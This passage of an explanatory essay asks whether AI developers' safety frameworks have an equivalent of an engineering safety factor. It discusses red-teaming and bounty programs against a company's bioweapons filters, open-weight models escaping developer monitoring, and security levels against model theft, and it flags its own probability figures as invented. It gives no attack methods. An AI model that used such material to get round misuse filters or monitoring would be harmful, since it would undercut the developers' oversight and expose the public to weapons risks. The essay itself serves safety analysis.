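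Developers can hire people to search for weak points before real attackers do. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes a goal to build an internal system that finds at least as many serious weaknesses in the company's filters for chemical and biological weapons as the hundreds of participants in its public reward program. The company says it met this goal in October 2026, after comparing an automated system with programs run on its biological weapons filters between April and September. Such searches are the closest equivalent to a static test of safeguards. They show what a known amount of effort can break, but a state might put in far more effort, and the result stops holding when attackers improve.

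Even strong safeguards may only delay the spread of a capability. Bengio and colleagues reported in 2025 that openly downloadable models were less than a year behind the leading closed ones. Once people can download and modify a model, its developer can no longer monitor how they use it or take it back. The delay helps if others use it to prepare, but a company can't tell from its own buffer whether they have.

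### Looking for a common unit

A wing's load and its strength are both forces, so an engineer can divide the strength by the load. None of the three companies' frameworks has an equivalent ratio for AI. The companies describe dangerous ability mainly by what a model could help people do, and they assess safeguards by how well they resist misuse and theft. A developer can therefore say that dangerous ability has grown and safeguards have improved without knowing which changed more.

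Anthropic's sixfold buffer came closest to an ordinary margin because it expressed both the model and the threshold in effective compute. However, the threshold's position on that scale was a forecast, and the buffer did not measure the strength of safeguards once a model had crossed the threshold.

Stelling and colleagues recommend pairing a measure of risk with a measure of how well the safeguards work. If the risk measure reached a set level, the safeguard measure would have to reach a matching level, and the developer would stop if it couldn't. For example, a company could require its filters to survive a certain number of hours of expert attack once a model passed a certain test of dangerous knowledge. This rule is useful, but the two measures have different units, and someone has to justify why the two levels match.

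Probability could connect them, as it does in building codes:

disasters a year = serious attempts a year × chance that an unguarded model makes an attempt succeed × share of attempts that get past the safeguards.

With 50 attempts, a chance of 1 in 1,000 and safeguards that stop 99%, the result is

50 × 0.001 × 0.01 = 0.0005,

or one disaster in 2,000 years. If the safeguards stop only 90%, it is one in 200 years. More ability and weaker safeguards now affect the same number, which a developer could compare with a limit. But all three inputs are invented here, and real estimates could easily be wrong by a factor of ten each. The companies' low scores on risk tolerance also mean that there is rarely a clear limit to compare the answer with.

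Protection against theft is further along because demand and capacity share a scale. RAND, a research organization, ranks attackers by their resources and skill, and defines each security level by the attackers it should stop. Anthropic recommends that the industry aim for roughly level 4 at its thresholds on new weapons and automated research, while Google's latest framework sets a new level, 2+, for misuse risks. A company with level 2 security that faces a level 4 attacker clearly has too little security. But the levels are only ranks and don't measure how much stronger level 4 is than level 2, so no one can calculate a factor of safety from them.
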